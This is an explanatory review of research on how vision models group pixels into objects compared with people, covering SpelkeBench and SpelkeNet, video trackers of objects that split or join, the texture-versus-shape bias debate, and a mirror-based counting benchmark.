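Since adults disagree, the human standard for a phrase should be a distribution, meaning how many people give each answer. Each distribution applies only to a particular wording and purpose. The adults who heard about hungry animals and paper gifts would have produced two very different distributions for the same Mandarin phrase.

Suppose 100 people see a photo of nine pairs of shoes and are asked "How many are there?", and 60 answer 18 while 40 answer nine. A model that always answers 18 will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. No other way of answering can do better, so a score of 60% doesn't show that the model divides the photo differently from people. Two randomly chosen people would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the tester instead asks "How many pairs are there?" and 98 people answer nine, a model that answers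 18 has used a different unit from almost everyone.

A model that copied the human split, answering 18 on 60% of occasions and nine on the rest, would agree with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always answered 18. Copying the split would also be a strange way to carry out instructions, because each user usually has one meaning in mind.

Three people per question are too few to show whether people agree. If people split 60–40 on a question, three randomly chosen people will all give the same answer 28% of the time, and the question will look clear when it isn't. With ten people, this happens less than 1% of the time.

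## Testing which parts of a scene a vision model groups as one object

Researchers can see how a vision system divides a photograph by having the system outline the things in it. They call each outlined set of pixels a segment. In most datasets for training and scoring these systems, categories determine which segments count as correct. For COCO and ADE20K, two standard datasets, annotators searched each image for things that matched a label such as "car" or "tree" and outlined them. Many datasets also have labels for "stuff", such as sky and ground, which doesn't come in separate pieces.

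Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) show in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* that these conventions, though useful for recognising things, can differ greatly from what moves together. One of their examples is SAM (Segment Anything), the family of Meta models that includes SAM 3. Earlier versions outline whatever a user clicks on, or everything in an image. SAM often gives a separate segment to a shadow, a logo on a bottle, or the lens of a camera, even though a printed logo moves with its bottle and a lens normally moves with its camera. EntitySeg, a dataset of densely outlined internet photographs, comes closer to what moves together but still includes walls, streets and fixed shelves, which don't move when pushed.

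### SpelkeBench

Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench to score models on how well they identify what moves together. For images from EntitySeg, they first removed every region that the dataset labels as "stuff". They then inspected the remaining regions by hand and removed things that people can't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. Finally, they chose 500 varied images in which all the remaining regions met their standard. They also used 50 images from OpenX-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings, and drew the outlines themselves because the collection has none.

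The paper describes SpelkeBench as 500 images, although its two sources add up to 550. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports scores on 547, which suggests that its researchers pooled the two sources and that three images are missing. Scores from different papers may therefore cover different images, which is worth checking before comparing them.

The researchers also decided for themselves what counts as movable, and they compared models only with one another. A SpelkeBench score therefore doesn't show how closely a model matches ordinary viewers, who might disagree about whether a heavy bookcase is movable. The annotators who outlined images for SAM 3 often disagreed about easier cases.

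### Measuring overlap

The usual way to compare a model's segment with the correct one is intersection over union, the number of pixels the two segments share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Suppose a mug covers 1,000 pixels and a model's segment covers 900, of which 800 are on the mug. Together they cover 1,100 pixels (1,000 + 900 − 800), so the score is 800/1,100, or 0.73. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

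This score mixes grouping errors with edge-tracing errors, which matter differently for instructions. If the model outlines only a 100-pixel logo on the mug, it scores 0.10, even if it traces the logo perfectly. If it outlines the whole mug plus a 100-pixel teaspoon leaning against it, it scores 0.91. That is higher than the score of the model that found only the mug but drew its edge badly, even though this model has treated two objects as one. A tester who wants to know how many objects a model picks out should look at the segments as well as the average score.

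SpelkeBench results include mean intersection over union and average recall. Recall is the share of the correct segments that the model finds, and a segment counts as found if the model's segment overlaps it by more than a given threshold. The researchers average recall over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, so more accurate edges also raise the score.

### How SpelkeNet finds a segment

Venkatesh and colleagues also built a model, SpelkeNet, that finds segments by predicting motion. They trained it on about 7,000 hours of varied video without object outlines. SpelkeNet represents small patches of an image as tokens and uses a second set of tokens for optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each patch moves by a later frame. Given a still photograph, it can generate movements that could plausibly come next.

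The procedure starts by finding what could move. The researchers add a token indicating that the camera is still, because otherwise any movement in the image could be due to the camera. For each location, they add up the probabilities SpelkeNet assigns to all movements above a minimum size. The resulting motion-affordance map has high values on cups and chairs and low values on floors and sky.

The researchers then pick a location with a high value and apply a virtual poke by adding a flow token that specifies how far and in what direction that location moves. The photograph itself doesn't change. SpelkeNet predicts how everything else moves as a result. It can predict the motion at every location at once, or go through the locations in random order so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. The second method is slower but works better for people, cloth and other things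 whose parts move in different but related ways.

A single poke isn't enough to show which parts of a scene the model groups together, because the same poke can have several outcomes. If someone pulls a person's hand, the hand may move by itself or the whole person may come with it. An earlier system, the Counterfactual World Model, makes only one prediction for each poke and tends to produce a blurred average of the two outcomes. SpelkeNet can generate several different predictions for the same poke. In the main test, the researchers used eight poke directions and three predictions for each.

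The method combines the predictions by scoring how well the movement at each location matches each poke, then averaging the scores. Each score is a dot product, which is positive when the two movements go the same way, negative when they go opposite ways, and zero when either is zero. Suppose the first poke pushes a mug 10 pixels to the right. SpelkeNet predicts that the mug's handle moves 9 pixels right, which gives 10 × 9 = 90. It also wrongly predicts that a nearby spoon drifts 4 pixels right, which gives 40. The next poke pushes the mug 10 pixels to the left. SpelkeNet now predicts that the handle moves 9 pixels left, which gives 90 again, but it still predicts that the spoon drifts 4 pixels right, which gives −40. On average, the handle scores 90 and the spoon scores 0.

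The last step is to choose a cut-off between the high and low averages using Otsu's method, a standard technique. Everything above the cut-off becomes the segment.

A follow-up paper, *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the averaging helps in a closely related model called PSI. Mean intersection over union rose from 0.59 with one poke to 0.68 with eight. A version trained without motion tokens scored 0.58, so the tokens helped by a similar amount.

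### How SpelkeNet compares with SAM

In the main test, each model received one point on each object and had to return that object's segment. Only SAM 2 had learned from outlines that people had drawn or checked.

| Model | Mean intersection over union | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SAM 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DINOv1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 (best version) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
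| Counterfactual World Model | 0.48 | 0.33 |

SpelkeNet's lead over SAM 2 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In the follow-up, PSI had the same scores as SpelkeNet, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over SAM 2 in mean intersection over union was 0.04 to 0.08. A small caveat is that SpelkeNet's training videos included recordings from OpenX, the source of the 50 robot images, though its training did not include the object outlines.

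When a user clicks on a point, SAM 2 proposes several segments, because the click could mean a label, a bottle or something else, and it gives each proposal a confidence score. The researchers used only the most confident proposal, so SAM 2 may have found the right movable object in one they didn't use. Venkatesh and colleagues later checked that this was better than choosing at random or taking the least confident proposal, but those checks don't show how often the right object was among the other proposals.

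A second test, in which the models received no points and had to outline everything they could find, suggests that SAM 2 often does find the movable object. SAM 2 had higher recall than SpelkeNet (0.62 against 0.46) and a higher mean intersection over union (0.68 against 0.57). But it also produced many segments that matched no movable object, so its average precision, the share of its segments that were correct, was only 0.11, against 0.35 for SpelkeNet. SAM 2 seems to produce separate segments for the bottle and for its label, cap and logo. Its weakness on this benchmark is partly in choosing which of those segments to return first when someone clicks.

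The DINO models, which learn from images without labels, make a different mistake. Researchers get segments from them by grouping parts of an image that produce similar internal activity. Two mugs of the same kind produce very similar activity, so they can end up as one segment, even though a person could pick up one and leave the other.

Scores for such models also depend heavily on how similar two parts must be before the researchers group them. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, the final layer of the newer DINOv3 scored 0.15 at one similarity cut-off and 0.55 at the next higher one. A low score may therefore result from a poor cut-off, so a fair comparison requires testing several for each model.

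### Moving objects in a photograph

A wrong segment can also spoil an action. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this with 3DEditBench, a set of 100 real photographs. Each comes with a point on an object, an instruction to move or rotate that object in three dimensions, and a second photograph showing the true result. A segmentation model first uses the point to pick out the object. An image-editing model then moves that segment and fills in the rest of the picture.

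The table shows edit adherence, which is the intersection over union between the object's region in the edited picture and its region in the real one.

| Editing model | With SAM's segment | With SpelkeNet's segment |
|---|---|---|
| LRAS-3D | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| LightningDrag | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionHandles | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| DiffusionAsShader | 0.50 | 0.64 |

SpelkeNet's segments gave better results than SAM's with all four editors. Only one of them, LRAS-3D, uses the same framework as SpelkeNet, so the improvement doesn't depend on sharing a framework. When SAM's segment covered only part of an object, the editor moved that part and left the rest behind.

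This is some of the clearest evidence that how a model divides a scene can cause it to carry out an instruction wrongly, because the instruction and the editor stayed the same and only the segment changed. But every task in 3DEditBench involves moving a whole object, which is what SpelkeNet's segments suit best. If the task were to recolour the logo on a bottle, a segment covering the whole bottle would ruin the edit.

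### Following objects that come apart

All of these tests use still images, but SAM 2 and SAM 3 can also track objects through video. Given an object's outline in the first frame, they look for that object in each later frame, relying largely on a memory of how it has looked so far. This works well if the object stays in one piece, but people constantly cut, open and assemble things.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, found that when an object changes form in a video, trackers mostly err by missing parts of it. On VOST, a set of first-person videos, over 70% of the pixels that the tracker SAM 2.1 marked belonged to the object, but it found only 54.5% of the object's pixels. When someone slices a red apple, the white pieces no longer look like the apple in the tracker's memory. When someone pulls a sheet of foil from its box, the tracker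 tends to keep marking the box and miss the foil.

Their system, TubeletGraph, looks for the missing pieces. It divides the first frame into regions and tracks all of them, then starts a new track whenever a region appears that no existing track covers. A new track counts as part of the original object if it starts close to where that object was and a separate image model rates the two as similar in kind, which are both cues that adults use too. The second condition excludes the hand that pulls out the foil.

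TubeletGraph found 63.8% of the object's pixels. Its overall tracking score, the average intersection over union across each video, improved less, from 48.4% to 51.0%, because it also included some things that weren't part of the object. The score rose more in the last quarter of each video, from 32.4% to 36.9%. Identifying the changes was much harder. TubeletGraph got both the timing and all the resulting pieces right in 12% of the 108 cases in which something broke into pieces.

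### Why better tracking can hide a split

TubeletGraph detects a change only after the tracker loses part of the object. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this becomes a problem as trackers improve. In one video, someone removes the rubber case from a Wii remote. SAM 2.1 loses the case, so TubeletGraph starts searching and finds two objects. SAM 3 keeps tracking the case, so the search never starts, and the remote and its case remain one object in the output.

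Gardenal and colleagues built TIPO, a system that checks every frame for changes. Suppose the tracker's segment for a pen splits into two patches. The cap may have come off, or a finger may be covering the middle. TIPO prompts SAM with a single point in each patch, one patch at a time, to outline whatever is there. If SAM outlines the whole pen both times, TIPO treats it as one pen. If SAM outlines only the cap and then only the body, TIPO proposes that the pen has separated into two pieces. A vision-language model then compares the current frame with earlier ones and accepts or rejects the proposal.

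The same check also detects when two objects become one, because a point on either then leads SAM to outline both. The check relies on a single point being ambiguous. When the researchers used four points in each patch, SAM tended to outline just that patch, and TIPO's score for detecting changes fell from 42.5 to 30.8.

SAM can often join the visible parts of a partly hidden object without motion cues. Adults can do the same when looking at a partly hidden rod, but four-month-olds can't.

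To test TIPO, Gardenal and colleagues made VISTA, a set of 50 videos with 256 transformations (124 assemblies and 132 disassemblies). The table gives three scores out of 100. The first measures how well the tracked pixels match the correct ones, ignoring which object they belong to. The second measures how well the system separates the objects in the last frame. The third measures how well it identifies the transformations. A system gets credit for a transformation only if it has roughly the right timing, the right number of objects before and after, and roughly the right outline for each object. The second and third scores combine precision and recall.

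| System | Pixels | Objects in last frame | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 alone | 83.1 | 40.6 | – |
| SAM 2.1 with TubeletGraph | 88.1 | 44.3 | 12.5 |
| SAM 2.1 with TIPO | 90.7 | 70.1 | 44.7 |
| SAM 3 alone | 87.9 | 38.2 | – |
| SAM 3 with TubeletGraph | 89.4 | 40.4 | 3.3 |
| SAM 3 with TIPO | 91.4 | 70.5 | 42.5 |

SAM 3 alone follows the right pixels almost as well as TIPO does, but it is far worse at separating them into objects, so the first column alone doesn't show most of the difference. TubeletGraph is at a disadvantage here because it can't detect assemblies, but TIPO also scores higher on disassemblies alone, 39.8 to 25.6 with SAM 2.1 and 50.2 to 4.9 with SAM 3.

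TIPO's advantage is less certain on videos that its own team didn't choose. On the 108 cases from TubeletGraph's benchmark, using SAM 2.1, TubeletGraph got both the timing and the pieces right in 13.0% and TIPO in 2.2%. With SAM 3, TIPO did better, at 12.3% against 6.5%. Gardenal and colleagues attribute TIPO's lower score with SAM 2.1 to a scoring rule that doesn't penalise false alarms. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 24% of TIPO's detections had the right timing, compared with 38% of TubeletGraph's. TIPO seems to need a tracker that gives it reasonably clean segments.

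### Running the video backwards

*Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026) describes a third system, which tracks everything in a video both forwards and backwards. If a new track appears partway through the forward pass and leads back to an existing object, something has come apart. Because an assembly looks like a disassembly in reverse, the same pattern in the backward pass means that something has been put together. A vision-language model then checks each case and corrects its timing.

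This system, ATLAS, was tested on 97 videos with 302 transformations. It got the timing, objects and descriptions all correct for 36% of the transformations, compared with 16% for simply running TubeletGraph in both directions. On TubeletGraph's benchmark, which has no assemblies, ATLAS did about as well as TubeletGraph.

Lam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 watch the video and name what changed, then had SAM 3 find the objects it named. GPT-4.1 gave the right time for 65% of the transformations, versus 58% for ATLAS. But the combination got both the time and the objects right for only 16%, compared with 43% for ATLAS. A model can therefore describe an event correctly while the system it is part of picks out the wrong objects, so a tester should score the description and the objects separately.

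The benchmarks differ on whether something remains the same object after it is taken apart or joined to something else. When someone takes the cap off a pen in VISTA, the annotators end the pen's track and start new ones for the cap and the body, even if the body looks almost unchanged. ATLAS keeps the original track for the body and adds one for the cap. This matches how people probably use the word "pen" in a request like "pass me the pen I was using", where they mean the body. ATLAS also had to leave out 20 videos from another benchmark because that benchmark's annotators kept tracking things like a puzzle piece after someone had put it in the puzzle. ATLAS treats the piece as part of a larger object from then on, though a person could reasonably count it either way.

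### When the user means the logo

What moves together is a good guide to what someone wants picked up, but other instructions refer to part of an object or to something that doesn't move. "Clean the lens" refers to one part of a camera, and "make the logo bigger" refers only to the logo on a bottle. Someone may also ask a robot to paint a wall, but SpelkeBench contains no walls, so a model could get a perfect score on it and still be unable to outline one.

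Sometimes the action shows which part the user means. Venkatesh and colleagues could get PSI to pick out a laptop's lid, rather than the whole computer, with a poke that closes the laptop. On a test of moving parts like this, PSI scored a mean intersection over union of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the next best system. But this method can't pick out a logo printed on a bottle, because every push that moves the logo also moves the bottle.

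Stacked objects cause the opposite problem. When the researchers poked the object at the bottom of a stack, SpelkeNet's segment included everything on top of it. This correctly predicts what would move, but someone who asks for the bottom book doesn't want the other books. Venkatesh and colleagues say that a robot clearing a table should treat a plate and its contents as one unit but treat a napkin lying on the plate separately. The food and the napkin both move with the plate, so the distinction depends on what people want to do with each.

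The correct segment depends on the instruction as well as the photograph. Given a photograph of a camera on a shelf, a tester could ask a model to outline what it would touch to clean the lens, what it would lift to pass the camera, and what it would paint to repaint the shelf. A model that outlines the whole camera each time has grouped parts that move together, but its outline is correct only for passing the camera.

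## What texture bias shows about recognising objects

Some of the best-known evidence that vision models differ from people comes from image classifiers, which name what is in a picture without outlining it. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, many classifiers answer "elephant", while nearly everyone answers "cat". Researchers call this texture bias. It doesn't show that these models also divide scenes into different objects than people do, because a classifier can get an object's name right and its boundary wrong, or vice versa.

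### The cue-conflict test

The test behind this finding comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard image classifiers. They apply small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. A CNN that could only use patches nine pixels wide had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Surface patterns might be enough to classify these photographs, although many researchers assumed that the later layers assembled edges into whole shapes.

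Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue mattered more by making images in which shape and texture pointed to different objects. They started with photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and used style transfer to repaint them with textures from other pictures. This gave 1,280 images covering 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture, so a network that answered "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin could recognise both the original cat and the elephant skin.

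Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same 16 categories and calculated shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 of these images. It names the shape's category for 30, the texture's category for 50, and something else for 20. Shape bias counts only the first two groups, so the network's shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%.

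People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, which many later studies also use, scored 22.1%. Even people told to go by texture often chose the shape.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by local texture. They traced this to the training images rather than the design of the networks. When they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer helped to predict the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%.

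### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. The icons people clicked on also showed each category's shape, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. A more basic objection is that a network might favour texture when it conflicts with shape, yet still recognise objects well without it.

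Burgert and colleagues therefore took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. To break up the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping most edges. Twenty people took a version of the test with written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

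| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small squares of the image were shuffled, even though this leaves most of the texture intact. That is hard to explain if the model mainly uses texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape. But smoothing the texture reduced its accuracy by about a fifth, compared with 2% for people, so it depended on texture more than people did.

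The method can't separate the cues completely either. Shuffling creates new edges where the squares meet, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. The results show that older CNNs relied on local detail, but they show less clearly which kind. They also show that better training removes much of the difference, and that CLIP comes close to people on all four measures.

### Problems with the images and the score

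Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape leaks into the texture cue. The categories that models recognised best from this cue were related to those they recognised best from silhouettes or edge drawings. If the cue contained only texture, there should have been little relation between them.

People also found the cues hard to recognise. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants scored 0.73 when naming the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 when naming the textures.

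A separate problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many shapes a model recognises. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a model gets worse at identifying textures. If the network in the made-up example gave only 10 texture answers instead of 50, its shape bias would double to 75%, though it would recognise no more shapes.

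Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they compressed networks by storing their numbers less precisely. As compression increased, shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. But on the researchers' new test, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

Limiting the possible answers also affects the results. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. With a restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Many of the answers counted in a shape-bias score may therefore be a network's best guess from a short list.

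The new test has 6,000 images with cleaner cues and scores shape and texture separately. Each score is 1 divided by the correct category's rank among all the model's choices, so a model gets 1 for ranking it first and 1/2 for ranking it second. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, Kim and colleagues chose categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, so the balance might be different for cats and elephants.

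### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Recognising a shape can mean recognising a part, such as an ear, or recognising how the ears, legs and body fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested the second ability with pairs of images, each pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it names both correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve this about 1% of the time.

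The pieces are identical, so a model that only detects what is in each piece can't tell the two images apart. It might use the small patterns where pieces meet, but CNNs limited to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that these patterns help little.

Scores varied widely among the 86 models in the study, and the best came close to people's. A vision model trained on category labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of similar size trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76% and 75%.

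Shape bias predicted these scores only roughly. The correlation was 0.64, so differences in shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in scores. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but did little to improve the anagram score. A model can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at how DINOv2, one of the higher scorers, combines the pieces. Its score fell sharply when they stopped patches in its middle layers from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away. A model would also need to combine distant patches to treat a whole wolf as one object. But the anagram test scores only the name, so it doesn't show whether the patches DINOv2 combines all belong to the wolf.

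### Training on a child's view of the world

Babies see a blurry world with little colour or contrast, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, based on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

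A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions on the developmental "diet". The one they tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. A balanced version reached 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version tuned for accuracy reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the standard network, at 65.0%.

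Contrast mattered most. Changing it alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for changing sharpness alone and 85% for the full diet. The order of the image changes also helped, because making them in random order gave a weaker shape bias.

Lu and colleagues also used a test that doesn't depend on conflicting textures. Its 6,874 pictures show scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged so that the whole picture forms a shape such as a cat. The standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, and one trained on repainted images did so in 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The network trained on the diet tuned for shape did much better, at 36.2%, but still missed most of the shapes.

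GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, but these two figures are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted such models to spot the shape, yet the prompt they give only asks the model to classify the image into one of 1,000 categories. A model that names the forest has given a reasonable answer, and might have found the cat if asked to look for it.

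Researchers still use shape bias to judge how closely models resemble people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of six measures to study how a network's training goal affects its resemblance to human vision. Chang Ortega and colleagues also mention, as a reason for caution, that an ordinary classifier can partly match the high shape bias often found in models that learn to generate images if someone filters the fine detail out of its input.

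### Models that use language

Training with language can also make an image classifier rely more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with help from a language model. In one method, the classifier learned to represent two categories as similar when their written descriptions were similar. In the other, the classifier passed image information through part of a language model before giving its final answer. Both methods increased the share of shape answers on a cue-conflict test. The classifiers were fairly small, so the result may not carry over to vision-language models. Gowda and colleagues leave open whether language guidance also helps with locating or outlining objects.

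In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed models a shape and asked which of three other pictures contained the same one, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Some shapes were outlines of familiar things, such as cars and cats, while others were irregular patches taken from photographs. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers rotated the shapes and gave both shape and background new textures.

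| | Irregular shapes | Familiar shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63% | 79% |
| Grok-2-vision | 77% | 85% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The gap between the columns is more informative. Eppel and colleagues think the models matched shapes largely by features they could put into words, such as "jagged" or "like a bird". In support of this, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the irregular shapes rose from 58% to 68% when it described each picture separately and a second model chose using only the descriptions. But the irregular shapes were also more complicated, which may explain part of the gap.

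A vision-language model's reliance on shape can also depend on whether it is given an image or a written description. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, taught versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT made-up words from a few examples. A green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model then had to name a yellow cube. The models usually went by shape rather than colour, and did so more strongly with photographs than with written descriptions. In text, they tended to favour whichever feature came first, so "shape cube and color red" produced more shape answers than "color red and shape cube". However, Claude had a stronger shape bias with text when the task was to pick the odd one out.

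Allen and colleagues tested colour, not texture, so their results don't bear directly on texture bias. But they show that a tester can't replace photographs with descriptions and expect the same behaviour. With a description, the model also doesn't have to pick out the object itself, because "a red cube" already specifies that there is one thing and what it is.

### Why a name doesn't show where an object ends

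All these tests measure what kind of thing a model reports, but the same name can fit very different boundaries. For example, a single bottle has no uniform texture, so Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many bottles side by side for "bottle texture". "Bottle" was the correct answer both for those pictures and for a picture of one bottle on a white background, so a network could get both right without distinguishing one bottle from many.

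The reverse is possible too. A robot sent to fetch an orange might bring back an orange rubber ball. It agrees with the user about where the ball begins and ends, but it has misread the instruction because it put the ball in the wrong category.

Relying on texture could still affect where a model draws the boundaries between objects. A model that groups areas with similar surfaces might treat two folded towels of the same cloth as one object, or a knife's wooden handle and metal blade as two. The DINO models make a related mistake when they merge similar mugs, but this doesn't show that texture is responsible, because the mugs are also the same kind of object.

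Geirhos and colleagues have some indirect evidence from using their networks in a system that draws boxes around objects and names them. The system scored 70.7 with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 75.1 with one trained on both original and repainted photographs, then trained further on the originals. They suggest that shape helps because the boxes follow an object's overall outline. But with the network trained only on repainted images, which had a shape bias of 81%, the system scored 70.6, no better than with the ordinary one. The score also depends on naming each object correctly, so the improvement may not come from better boundaries at all.

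In shape-matching tests by Eppel and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched irregular, unrotated shapes correctly every time when they were white on black, but only 78% of the time when shape and background both had textures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 73%. The models may have had trouble finding the edge between shape and background, or they may have found it but the change of surface interfered with the matching. Asking them to outline the shape as well as match it would help distinguish these explanations.

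A more direct test would keep the category fixed and change only the surfaces. A tester could photograph two touching boxes wrapped in the same paper, two touching boxes wrapped in different papers, and one box wrapped half in each paper. A model whose boundaries follow texture should merge the two boxes in matching paper and split the single box. To test whether relying on texture causes these errors, the tester could train one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on repainted images, add the same outlining system to both, and check whether the copy that relies less on texture makes fewer errors.

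People would have to see the same photographs, because two touching boxes in the same wrapping may look like one box to them too.

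## Testing whether a model counts the unit it was asked for

Asking a model for a count is a simple way to find out what it treats as one thing, but a wrong answer can have several causes. The model may have counted a different unit, missed some objects, or found them all but given the wrong number. Photographs with mirrors help separate these causes, because a mirror can show a second image of an object, such as a cup, without adding another object.

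### One photograph with four correct counts

In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a counting test from 546 photographs with mirrors or glass. In one photograph, cats appear in five places, two of which are reflections. One reflection shows a cat that is also visible directly, and the other shows a cat that appears nowhere else in the picture. The correct count therefore depends on whether the question asks for appearances of cats (five), different cats (four) or cats visible directly (three).

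| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many times does a cat appear? | 5 |
| How many different cats are there? | 4 |
| How many reflections of cats are there? | 2 |
| How many cats are visible both directly and in reflection? | 1 |

A model that answers five to the second question may have counted appearances instead of cats, which is a mistake about the unit. It may instead have counted cats but treated one cat's reflection as another cat, which is a mistake about identity. A tester can distinguish these mistakes by pointing to the two appearances and asking whether they show the same cat.

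The four questions come from the test's four families: appearances, physical objects, how each appearance reaches the camera (directly, by reflection or through glass), and how the appearances match up with the objects. An annotator marked every appearance with a point, labelled how it reached the camera, and linked appearances of the same object, then wrote questions that could be answered from these marks. A second person checked the marks, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the answers against them, and a third person settled any problems it flagged. This produced 4,595 questions in 651 groups, each covering one type of object in one photograph.

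Lu and colleagues measure each error relative to the correct count, so answering five cats instead of four is a 25% error. They cap errors at 100%. To score a group, they average the errors within each family, subtract each average from 1 and multiply the results. If a model makes only that one mistake on the four cat questions, its score is 1 × 0.75 × 1 × 1, or 75 out of 100. If it also says that two cats are visible both ways instead of one, that error is 100% and the group scores 0. A stricter measure is the share of groups in which every answer is exactly right.

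### How people and models did

Five people each answered all the questions. The table compares their average with four of the 40 models. The first four columns give the average relative error for each family, so lower is better.

| | Appearances | Objects | How seen | Matching | Overall score | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59% | 0.83% | 1.05% | 2.21% | 97.10 | 95.98% |
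| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.08% | 27.36% | 30.62% | 33.88% | 36.45 | 13.36% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 20.31% | 32.10% | 28.69% | 43.04% | 29.61 | 7.83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.89% | 32.42% | 29.66% | 44.68% | 28.84 | 7.37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.87% | 37.72% | 30.99% | 47.83% | 20.77 | 3.38% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score of the models tested, at 36.45. The others included three versions of GPT-5.6 and models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families, but no Claude model and no other Gemini model. Newer models may score higher.

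People did well partly because the researchers kept only photographs that a careful viewer could count reliably. Scoring whole groups also makes the models look worse than scoring individual answers would. A model that got 70% of questions right, with its errors spread at random, would answer every question correctly in only about 8% of seven-question groups (0.7⁷).

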